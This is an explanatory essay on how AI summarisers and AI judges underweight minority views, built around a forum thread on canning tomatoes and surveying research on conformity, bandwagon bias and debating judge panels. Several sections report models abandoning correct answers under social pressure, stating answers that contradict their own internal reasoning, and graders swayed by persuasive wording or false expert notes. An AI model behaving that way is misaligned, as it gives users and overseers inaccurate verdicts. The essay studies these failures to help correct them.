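In the canning thread, an AI could give each side space in proportion to its numbers, which here means 35 words for the fourteen who defend the old recipe and five for the two who object:

> Members overwhelmingly consider the old recipe safe. They have canned tomatoes this way, without lemon juice or citric acid, for as long as they can remember, and none reports anyone falling ill. Two members worry about acidity.

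All of this is accurate, but a reader won't learn that anyone has tested acidity, and "worry" makes a measured limit sound like anxiety. The 35 words also make the majority's case look fuller than it is, because they contain only one reason, which fourteen people repeated.

The AI could instead organise the summary by distinct reasons:

> Members disagree about the old recipe. Supporters have used it for years without illness, while critics cite tested acidity limits that tomatoes do not reliably meet without added acid.

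The reader now gets the acidity argument but not the count, and could easily assume an even split. The reader also doesn't learn how well each reason supports its conclusion. In this format, an objection based on a horoscope would have taken up as much space as the one based on acidity limits.

Both versions would probably pass some automatic tests. *ThreadSumm* (2026), a paper on summarising nested discussions, sorts a thread's sentences into five clusters of similar opinions and counts a cluster as covered if any one sentence of the summary is close enough to it in meaning. "Two members worry about acidity" might well qualify. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) measures how widely the sources share the opinions in a summary. This measure would catch an invented consensus, but a summary could score well by leaving out the two dissenters.

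### How much minority opinions lose

The most detailed evidence on how AI summaries treat minority views comes from DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions, on subjects such as refugees, tariffs and tipping, the researchers collected written opinions from 300 people in the United States, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Five AI models then wrote 750 summaries of different-sized sets of these opinions.

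Six new participants judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 human judgments. Each participant first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

General-purpose AI models were poor substitutes for these human judges. Their ratings of the same summaries never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. Some disagreement is unavoidable because each rating reflects one person's taste. But a small model that the researchers trained on the human judgments reached about 0.48, so the general models missed patterns in the ratings that a model could learn.

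The researchers used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall quality varied little, from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority view in two ways. They asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to compare the meaning of the texts and pick out the most unusual ones within each stance or topic.

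Both kinds of minority scored lower on representation. For people who saw themselves as a minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For minority opinions picked by software, it was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the minorities picked by software scored 0.036 lower on average, and every model showed this gap. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower.

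The researchers converted these scores to the five-point scale that the human judges used, where 0.036 equals about 0.3 of a point and 0.08 equals about 0.6. So the typical disadvantage is small but very consistent.

Some of the gap may be fair, however. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 people's experiences can reasonably leave that out. The trained judge, whose scores agree only moderately with people's, may also score unusual texts lower because it interprets them less accurately. The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Neither identifies people who were outnumbered and right, so the size of the gap for a correct minority is still unknown.

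### Speakers and arguments that drop out

An opinion's place in the list made no consistent difference in DeliberationBank, but a speech's place in the debate mattered a great deal in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five models summarised 50 debates from the European Parliament. For each of the 1,242 speeches, another model tried to reconstruct what the speaker had said from the summary alone. The researchers compared the result with the original speech, so speakers scored low if the summary omitted them or attributed their views to someone else.

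The summaries generally covered people who spoke in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely. Anthropic's Claude models favoured early speakers, and speaking order affected GPT-5 least. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't fix the problem.

The two studies' results may differ because the studies measured different things. Among hundreds of short opinions, many are nearly the same, so a model that skips one in the middle can find its content elsewhere. A parliamentary summary has to credit each speaker by name. A lone dissenter in a long thread is more like the parliamentary speaker, because a model that misses the dissenter's post won't find the argument in another one.

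Arguments can also disappear before anyone writes a summary, if people use AI to draft their posts. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the essays by all five models favored keeping basic hygiene but relaxing about the rest, as did only two of the nine human essays.

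Newspapers tend to invite contributors who will disagree, so an ordinary thread probably has less variety than the 65.3% figure suggests. More worryingly for minorities, when the researchers asked the five models for varied answers, the models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Kim and colleagues also found that automatic evaluators built to predict human preferences favoured common arguments. Training a summariser with such an evaluator could make the summariser worse at preserving rare arguments.

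### Working out the opinions before writing

Most AI summarisers decide which views to keep while they write. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the two jobs. They tested their method on film reviews, in three steps:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot and the performances.
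2. A formula merges these records into one overall description of the film.
3. A model turns the merged description into prose, without seeing the reviews or deciding which opinions to keep.

The formula looks for the description that disagrees least with the critics as a group. In its simplest form, it minimises

D(ω) = d(ω, K<sub>1</sub>) + d(ω, K<sub>2</sub>) + … + d(ω, K<sub>n</sub>)

Here ω is a possible description, K<sub>1</sub> to K<sub>n</sub> are the records of the n critics, and d is the number of points on which the description and a critic differ.

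The method helped weak models most. An AI judge scored how well the summaries preserved disagreements, from 1 to 10. A small Llama model's score rose from 1.18 when it combined the reviews as it wrote to 6.42 when it used merged opinions. The stronger Qwen3-14B's score rose from 6.36 to 6.71. GPT-5 scored 6.66 while combining reviews as it wrote, so today's best models may gain little in quality from the method. It would still produce a record of each person's opinion that someone could check.

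For a factual dispute, developers need to choose the merging rule carefully because, like the formulas for argument graphs, it partly decides how much a head count matters. In the canning thread, "safe" conflicts with the views of two posters and "unsafe" with those of fourteen, so the simple sum selects "safe" and drops the objection before the model starts writing. If a developer instead minimised the largest disagreement with any one person, both answers would score 1. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied answers, so the result would be "mixed", but an even split would also give "mixed".

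The record is also too brief to include an argument. "Safety: negative", for example, leaves out pH. A summariser for disputes should record each poster's verdict, reason and source, and how many people support each reason, instead of merging everything into one answer.

### Summarising in stages

Cunningham and colleagues' best method for mid-debate speakers used a fuller record. A model first summarised each speech separately, noting the issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combined these summaries into one text. The table gives the average scores that their published regression implies, where 1 is a perfect match with the original speech.

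| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Working in stages made the scores more even, partly by lowering those of the speakers who had done best. But the models still represented speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations, and the Claude models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully. Reading each post in a forum thread separately might also make a model less likely to conform to the majority, since its input wouldn't yet show how many others agreed.

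The way the stages group people also matters. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and then among the groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions that nobody can check.

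But suppose 125 of the residents share an objection and sit at random. A table would have one or two of them on average, and the chance that they make up half of any given table is below 0.5%. If each table's statement dropped views held by one or two people, the objection could disappear in the first round. Grouping posts by reason before summarising them would avoid this.

### Letting dissenters correct the draft

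Another remedy is to show people the summary and ask what it got wrong. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this using Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election using the predicted rankings. Members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to produce a new set of statements for another vote.

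Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were group members with some training and a bonus for success, not professionals. Outside readers thought the machine captured the majority's view better than the mediators did, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

The criticism round gave minorities more influence. The researchers analysed where each text fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, and estimated how much each side had influenced the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29. After the criticisms, it rose to 0.36. Groups still preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of comparisons, so the majority didn't seem to mind.

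Across the experiments, people's opinions also shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and in one set of groups the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. That may be welcome on a question like the voting age, but on a factual question a group could become more united around a mistake, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If fourteen canners and two critics used it, they might all endorse a polite statement that left open whether the recipe was safe.

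Later work has extended the method and also questioned its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that people can endorse a statement that fairly records their disagreement. In their 2026 follow-up, they point out that organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate for people to spare them the reading and writing, but a dissenter's criticism would then depend on whether the representative had understood the objection.

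A forum could borrow only the criticism round. Before posting a summary, an AI could ask the main dissenters whether it states their argument correctly. The dissenters shouldn't have a veto, because participants can try to steer such summaries through what they post. Gudiño-Rosero examines this risk in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

### Equal space and false balance

A summariser that always gave minority views more room would make the opposite error, false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant when there is a clear consensus or the evidence favours one side. The term comes from criticism of journalism, especially climate coverage, where quoting one scientist and one denier can suggest that experts are evenly divided.

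Telling readers where experts stand helps to some extent. Northwestern University (2022) reports a study by Megan Imundo and David Rapp in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus on climate change reduced the weight readers gave to deniers. But Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes experiments in which seeing two opposing views was enough to make people think experts disagreed, even when they also learned how much support each view had. These results are compatible because a statement of consensus can reduce the effect without removing it.

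*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found almost no false balance when three AI models answered science questions, even for sceptical users. When users were sceptical, one of the three, a Llama model, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. A request to summarise a thread may carry a higher risk of false balance, because it encourages the model to present both sides.

Journalists have an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* quotes a definition that asks them to "find out where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell their audience. An AI summarising a forum should add one more distinction, between what the forum's members think and what the evidence supports. For the canning thread, that could look like this:

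> Fourteen of the sixteen posters say the recipe is safe because they have used it for years without illness. Two say it is unsafe, and one cites tested acidity limits. Official guidance supports adding acid, because some tomatoes are not acidic enough to prevent botulism. Botulism is so rare that years without illness would be likely even if the recipe were unsafe.

The first two sentences report the thread, and the last two openly judge it. A reader who distrusts the AI's judgment can ignore the last two and still have an accurate account of who said what. If the AI can't check the evidence, it should say so in those last two sentences instead of letting the count or the space given to each view imply an answer.

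Reporting support and evidence separately also protects a majority that is right. If the positions were reversed, two posters would be citing pH readings from one garden against the fourteen's advice to add lemon juice. A summary organized by distinct reasons might make those readings look more impressive than the tested recipe. Separate reporting would show the reader that only two people object and that their readings prove little.

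## What pulls a model's judgment away from the arguments

Even when an AI reports the evidence separately from how many people take each side, the numbers can affect how it reads the evidence. Researchers have changed models' verdicts without adding any good arguments, by showing the models what the majority thinks, letting them talk to other AI judges, and making a wrong answer sound more persuasive. Models also tend to rate an argument higher when they agree with its conclusion. Some changes of verdict are sensible, because a majority may know something the model doesn't, and only certain experiments can distinguish those changes from mistakes.

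### Following a majority to a plausible answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many volunteers repeated it. Researchers now run similar conformity tests on language models, measuring how far a model shifts towards an answer when told that others have given it.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled each blank 100 times, revealing the words it favoured. It then answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had picked the word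 it chose less often.

When the participants picked another of the model's own frequent words, the model chose that word 22 percentage points more often with one participant and 49 points more often with ten. With ten participants, a word that the model had never written but was close in meaning to its favourite gained 30 points, and a word with a partly similar meaning gained 24. A word with a very different meaning gained nothing. The shifts were almost the same with five participants as with ten. For the model's own frequent words, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

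These shifts may be reasonable, because several words fit each blank and other people's choices are some evidence of which fits best. Suppose a model picks a word 25% of the time when it answers alone, and that this share reflects its confidence. A rise of 22 points would be the right response to one person who picks the better word about 73% of the time. A rise of 49 points would be right for ten such people if their answers had a correlation of about 0.4, which would make them worth only about 2.2 independent opinions. The 25% is invented, and how often a model gives an answer may not reflect how confident it is. But someone who weighed the evidence sensibly would also shift most on answers that already seemed plausible, and would shift less with each extra person.

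The experiment shows that current frontier models respond to a reported majority, and that the response depends on how plausible the majority's answer is. That matters for real disputes, where each side's answer is often plausible. The experiment can't show whether a majority would outweigh a good argument, because nobody in it gives reasons. It also can't show a loss of accuracy, because the blanks have no single right answer. A model that knows the limit of pH 4.6 might ignore the fourteen people in the canning thread, but reasonably follow fourteen people on an obscure question about an old machine.

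### Telling evidence from pressure

Following others is rational if their answers carry information the model lacks and the model shifts its judgment about as far as that information justifies, which the odds described earlier can estimate. It is an error if the model responds to something that has no bearing on the truth, or ignores a difference that has one. Researchers can't tell the two apart by counting how often a model changes its answer. They have to vary the social pressure while holding the evidence fixed, or the reverse.

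In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that some colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five followed more often when the vote would count in a performance review. A performance review has no bearing on which fruit looks better, so the extra conformity can't be a response to evidence.

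The same researchers also told the models that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models then agreed with the colleagues more often, which is the reasonable kind of conformity. The models tested were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Giving way to colleagues over a fruit display can also be good manners, but manners don't justify giving way when an AI is judging whether a recipe is safe.

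*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models conform even without a crowd. Six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) answered questions with a right answer. Hu and Qu then inserted six lines stating the same wrong answer, varied who appeared to have written them, and had each model answer again.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that the models abandoned |
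|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer stated | 10.3% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines from nobody in particular | 66.5% |
| Six lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity therefore didn't depend on attributing the claims to people. Removing usernames from a thread wouldn't protect such a model from fourteen repetitions of "it's safe". In another test on two of the models, a single unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while a line from a single named speaker changed 51.3%.

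When Hu and Qu attributed lines such as "The answer is B" to an unrelated random string, the same two models still abandoned 52.0% of their correct answers. A model might reasonably treat an unexplained line as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt, but that doesn't seem to explain this result. The models also seem to have followed true and false statements about equally. They corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes after reading unattributed lines that gave the right answer, and abandoned 66.5% of their right answers after reading unattributed lines that gave a wrong one. The comparison is rough because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, but it gives little sign that the models checked what they read.

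These results may not carry over to larger models. Hu and Qu usually pushed the wrong answer that the model already rated most likely, but even a randomly chosen wrong answer overturned 60.7% of correct answers. By contrast, the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested hardly ever followed a crowd to an answer far from their own.

### Recognising good evidence without using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) changed the evidence instead. They wrote 500 scenarios with conflicting reports and varied where each report came from. When a second speaker relayed the first one's observation, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by only 5.7 percentage points. Giving the second speaker a separate observation shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 58.7 points, GPT-5.4's by 75.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. So these models could discount repetition when the prompt stated who had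 seen what, but people in ordinary threads seldom state this.

The models were less consistent about a source's track record. In one test, two sources disagreed and differed only in their track records, with one right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the records. A model that always picked the likelier answer would change sides every time, a shift of 100 points.

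| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in its choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Every model in the table could say which source was more reliable, but some barely used that knowledge. An AI may therefore correctly explain why fourteen clean records are weak evidence and still give them too much weight. Clearer prompts helped some models. When Zhang and colleagues added a rule for weighing the facts to a prompt that already organised them in a ledger, the effect of a source's record rose by 39 to 47 points in two Qwen models.

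Models can also fail to distinguish strong from weak social signals. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, and that the rate did not rise steadily as the norm's backing went from a casual remark by a few people to an order from an executive. That study concerns norms rather than facts, so going along with a casual remark may sometimes be harmless. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) is more worrying for factual disputes. It found that larger groups influenced models more, but that labeling a group as experts mattered more than its size. Real expertise deserves that weight, but anyone on a forum can claim to be a food scientist.

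A false expert opinion can sway an AI judge even when the judge checks the facts for itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether another AI had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had first received a false note from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. The failing score was clearly an error, because the judge had inspected the rows itself and should have trusted what it found over the note.

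### Giving in while still working out the right answer

A model that adopts a majority's answer may still be computing the facts behind its own answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for this in four open models using two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted AI participants all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to it in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

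The researchers decoded each model's internal activity as it began its second answer and looked for the middle step, which nobody in the conversation had mentioned. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the correct middle step was among the 100 most likely tokens (words or parts of words) 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated step. The gap was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 24 for Gemma 4, but only 3 for Llama 3.1. When the researchers hid each model's first answer from it, the gap was at least 25 points for all four, so a model could work out the step again from the question while stating something that contradicted that step.

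A network can represent a fact without relying on it, so Ni and Zou avoid saying that these models privately knew the right answer. Artificially strengthening the missing step brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated step. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. When copies of a model debated freely, a first-round vote based on answers read from their internal activity was no more accurate than a vote on their stated answers.

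When the first answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B switched in 89% of cases instead of 8%, which suggests that seeing the answer had kept it from switching. Llama switched less often, in 71% of cases instead of 90%. Asking an AI to write down its assessment before it sees the count could therefore help some models resist a wrong majority, but developers would have to check that it works for their model. It could also make a model stick to a first answer that the majority had rightly rejected.

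### Panels that agree too easily

Developers sometimes use several AI judges instead of one, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out. As with human voters, this works only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared AI groups with 100 recorded human groups that had discussed the Wason card puzzle. In its usual form, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which ones they must turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". People often get it wrong. Shao created one AI agent for each person, gave it the answer that person had held before the discussion, and let the agents talk. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either a chat or a reasoning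 mode.

Shao's fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every human had spoken. The humans reached full agreement in 51.1% of them, the chat agents in 85.2% and the reasoning agents in 95.6%. The human figure for all 100 groups ranges from 24% to 57%, depending on how one counts people who stayed silent or never submitted a final answer. The AI groups agreed more often by any of these measures.

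The reasoning groups' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the classic puzzle, 84% of them agreed on the correct cards and 12% on wrong ones. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The reasoning groups were still unanimous 98.7% of the time, but only 24.7% agreed on the right answer and 74.0% on a wrong one.

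Conformity explains only part of this. When the agents couldn't see one another's messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% among the chat agents, but only from 100% to 91% among the reasoning agents. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer separately, as one would expect from copies of one model, so telling them to resist the majority would have changed little.

### What one round of debate removes

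A panel of different models avoids that problem at first, but it can lose its variety once the models see one another's answers. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether pieces of code were correct, which Shu could check by running the code. The models first voted independently, then each voted again after reading the other six models' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

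If the judges had been persuading one another, removing their reasons should have prevented most of the change. Shu tested this on a matched set of 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Share of the rise in unanimity it reproduced |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
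| Real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Most of the new agreement came from asking the judges to look again, and much of the rest came from showing them how the others had voted. Adding the others' reasons, as in a full debate, raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more. The test with random verdicts gives the clearest evidence of error. Those verdicts carried no information about the code, yet 89.5% of vote changes went towards the random majority.

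The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against debate than it may seem. Shu could follow only 291 of the 600 pieces of code through every round because some judges gave unreadable answers, especially on contested cases, so the remaining cases were mostly easy. Among the cases that remained after the first round of debate, the majority of judges had already been right 92% of the time, which left debate little room to improve accuracy.

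Losing the disagreement is a problem regardless, because it had been a useful warning. In the blind vote on all 600 pieces of code, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the judges split four to three and 85.5% otherwise. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors in the group that Shu followed throughout. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. A forum that used such a panel should keep the first votes and send split decisions to a person before the judges see one another's answers.

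Debate can also make AI judges more sensitive to claims about what most people believe. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined bandwagon bias as a preference for whatever most people believe, whether or not it is correct, and tested for it by adding statements such as "90% believe that R1 is better". *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this test on judges that debated with a critic. When the researchers added such a statement to a standard set of questions, one judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, kept its verdict 72.8% of the time. After one round of debate with a critic based on DeepSeek-V3, the figure fell to 64.2%. With a Llama critic, it was almost unchanged at 72.1%.

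Some of that fall may have nothing to do with majorities, because debate may have made the judge's verdicts more erratic in general. They also became less stable when Ma and colleagues changed the order of the answers or made one longer. Ye and colleagues had measured that ordinary inconsistency with a repeat run that had no added statement. Designs with a separate "meta-judge", which read several independent judgments before deciding, held up better than debate, especially when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict instead of picking one of those it had read.

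### When discussion rescues a correct minority

Discussion can still help if dissenters speak up and the others can recognise that they are right. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, describe this with three rates. The first, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The second, a, is how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately too. The third, γ (gamma), is the net rate at which agents that see dissent change to the correct answer rather than away from it. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority's share of the group is multiplied in each round by about

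1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

If this is above 1, the minority grows. That happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. A correct minority of 10% grows to 12.7% in one round if dissenters hide their view 30% of the time, but shrinks to 7.2% if they hide it 80% of the time. Under this formula, honesty alone isn't enough. If agents that reconsider are as likely to end up wrong as right, γ is zero, and a small correct minority can't grow even if its members never hide their view.

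Mansuri and colleagues tested the model's predictions on nine language models, using puzzles in which each agent held some of the clues. As predicted, discussion improved accuracy less the further a group was above its critical value, and agents hid their dissent less when told to answer honestly. Turning off the models' reasoning mode also made discussion more useful, because agents that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately and less likely to reconsider when they met a minority view. The agents exchanged only recommendations and single clues in a fixed format, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a fully argued case.

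### Rating an argument by its conclusion

A model can misjudge a minority's argument without seeing any votes, because it already has its own view. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were (*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, 2026). One-sentence claims that matched a model's trained beliefs scored 6 or 7 out of 7, while well-made arguments for the opposite view scored 1 or 2, even when the researchers told the model to judge only the rhetoric.

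In one pair of examples, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a score of 6. Human raters gave both sentences 1 because neither offers a reason. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model rated the claim highly even though its own explanation described the claim as lacking evidence. This resembles the track-record test above, where models identified the better source but didn't act on it.

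To show that beliefs cause the effect, the researchers invented a person called Soriel Anvik and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. Its rating for the bare claim "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents moved the ratings the other way. Because Anvik doesn't exist, the changes reflected the training documents rather than any facts about him.

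A model judging a dispute has to use what it knows, so favouring its own beliefs is not always a fault. A model deciding whether bleach cures COVID-19 should rely on its medical knowledge. In a fact-checking test by Zahraei and colleagues, when the supplied documents supported misinformation, Gemma 2 9B rejected them about 90% of the time. Rejecting them is a failure if the task is to report what a document says, but not if the task is to find out what is true.

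A model misjudges a dispute when it uses its initial belief twice, first as a starting point and again to discount the evidence that should change its mind. Suppose that before reading a thread, an AI puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the minority is wrong. The minority then posts an argument that should count 10 to 1 in its favour, so the AI should end up at 2.5 to 1 for the minority. If its initial doubt makes it value the argument at only 2 to 1, it ends up at 2 to 1 against. An AI trained mostly on mainstream opinion will make this mistake most often against unpopular views, including correct ones. The same bias will sometimes protect it from a clever argument against a majority that is right.

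None of the four prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried removed the bias on harmful claims and misinformation. On other judging tasks, asking for explicit reasoning made it worse in 40% of conditions. But the size of the bias varied a lot between models. When two debaters gave speeches with identical structures about harmful stereotypes, Gemma 2 9B scored the one on the true side 2.22 points higher, while OLMo 3 7B scored that debater only 0.36 points higher. The researchers break down results mostly for small or older models, so these figures don't establish how biased the latest frontier models are.

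### Persuasive wording

Persuasive wording can make a model overvalue an argument, just as disagreement with a conclusion can make it undervalue one. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested the effect of wording on mathematics, where presentation doesn't change whether a solution is correct. The researchers added seven kinds of persuasive language to otherwise identical solutions, including flattery, appeals to pity or authority, and claims of majority support. This raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average, and appeals to consistency had the largest effect.

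In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, persuasion techniques inflated the scores that AI judges gave. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the four judges in the main results, but appeals to returning a favour still inflated its scores on five of the six sets of problems. Larger models were not much safer than smaller ones, combining techniques increased the effect, and warning the judges didn't remove it. The models are old by now. An average inflation of 8% matters mainly when two answers are nearly level, which may be the case when a correct minority's plainly written argument is judged against a well-written mistake.

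Comparing AI judges with people may not reveal this weakness, because people respond to style and tone too. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) used more than 600 debate speeches that many people had rated, and found that the strongest models often ranked speeches as the human raters did, though they gave lower scores. An AI that matched the raters perfectly could still reward the fourteen posters' kitchen stories for the same reasons the audience liked them.

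An AI judge can't simply become harder to persuade, because it would then stick with the majority in cases where numbers swayed it at first but the minority was right. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this tension in legal decisions, where a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. The researchers chose hard legal questions with no agreed answer, so their results show how far arguments moved a model but not whether it should have moved.

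Researchers can measure the two failings separately when they have labels for which arguments succeeded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asks models whether a reply would change the view expressed in an original post, then compares their answers with whether people had recorded a change of mind. It measures how often a model accepts replies that worked and how often it accepts replies that didn't. A changed mind doesn't prove that an argument was sound, but researchers could calculate the same two rates with labels for soundness. If an AI accepted 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an argument is sound by only 1.5, the same as a vote from one poster who is right 60% of the time.

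## Training models to recognise a correct minority

Warnings and careful prompts often fail to stop a model from misjudging an argument, so some developers have tried training instead. They have made the most progress in mathematics, where problems have known answers, so a program can check whether the majority or a dissenter was right.

### Learning from eight solutions

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called AggLM to read several attempts at a competition problem and write a final solution. They started with about 40,000 problems, used an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write 128 solutions to each, and divided these into 16 sets of eight. AggLM, which began as a copy of the same model, received a problem and one set at a time. The researchers told it that any, all or none of the eight solutions might be correct, and instructed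 it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas.

AggLM received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of how many of the eight solutions had the same answer. It made eight attempts at each set of solutions. The training method, GRPO, raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

The researchers called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. The full collection had 2.7 easy sets for every hard one. For the main version of AggLM, they kept all the hard sets and added one easy set for every two hard ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from two years of two American competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 30 problems in each.

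| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.91 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 22.84 |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.92 | 45.89 | 29.01 | 26.72 |
| Untrained model reading the eight | 63.57 | 44.85 | 29.52 | 27.91 |
| AggLM, hard sets only | 64.22 | 46.06 | 27.80 | 28.73 |
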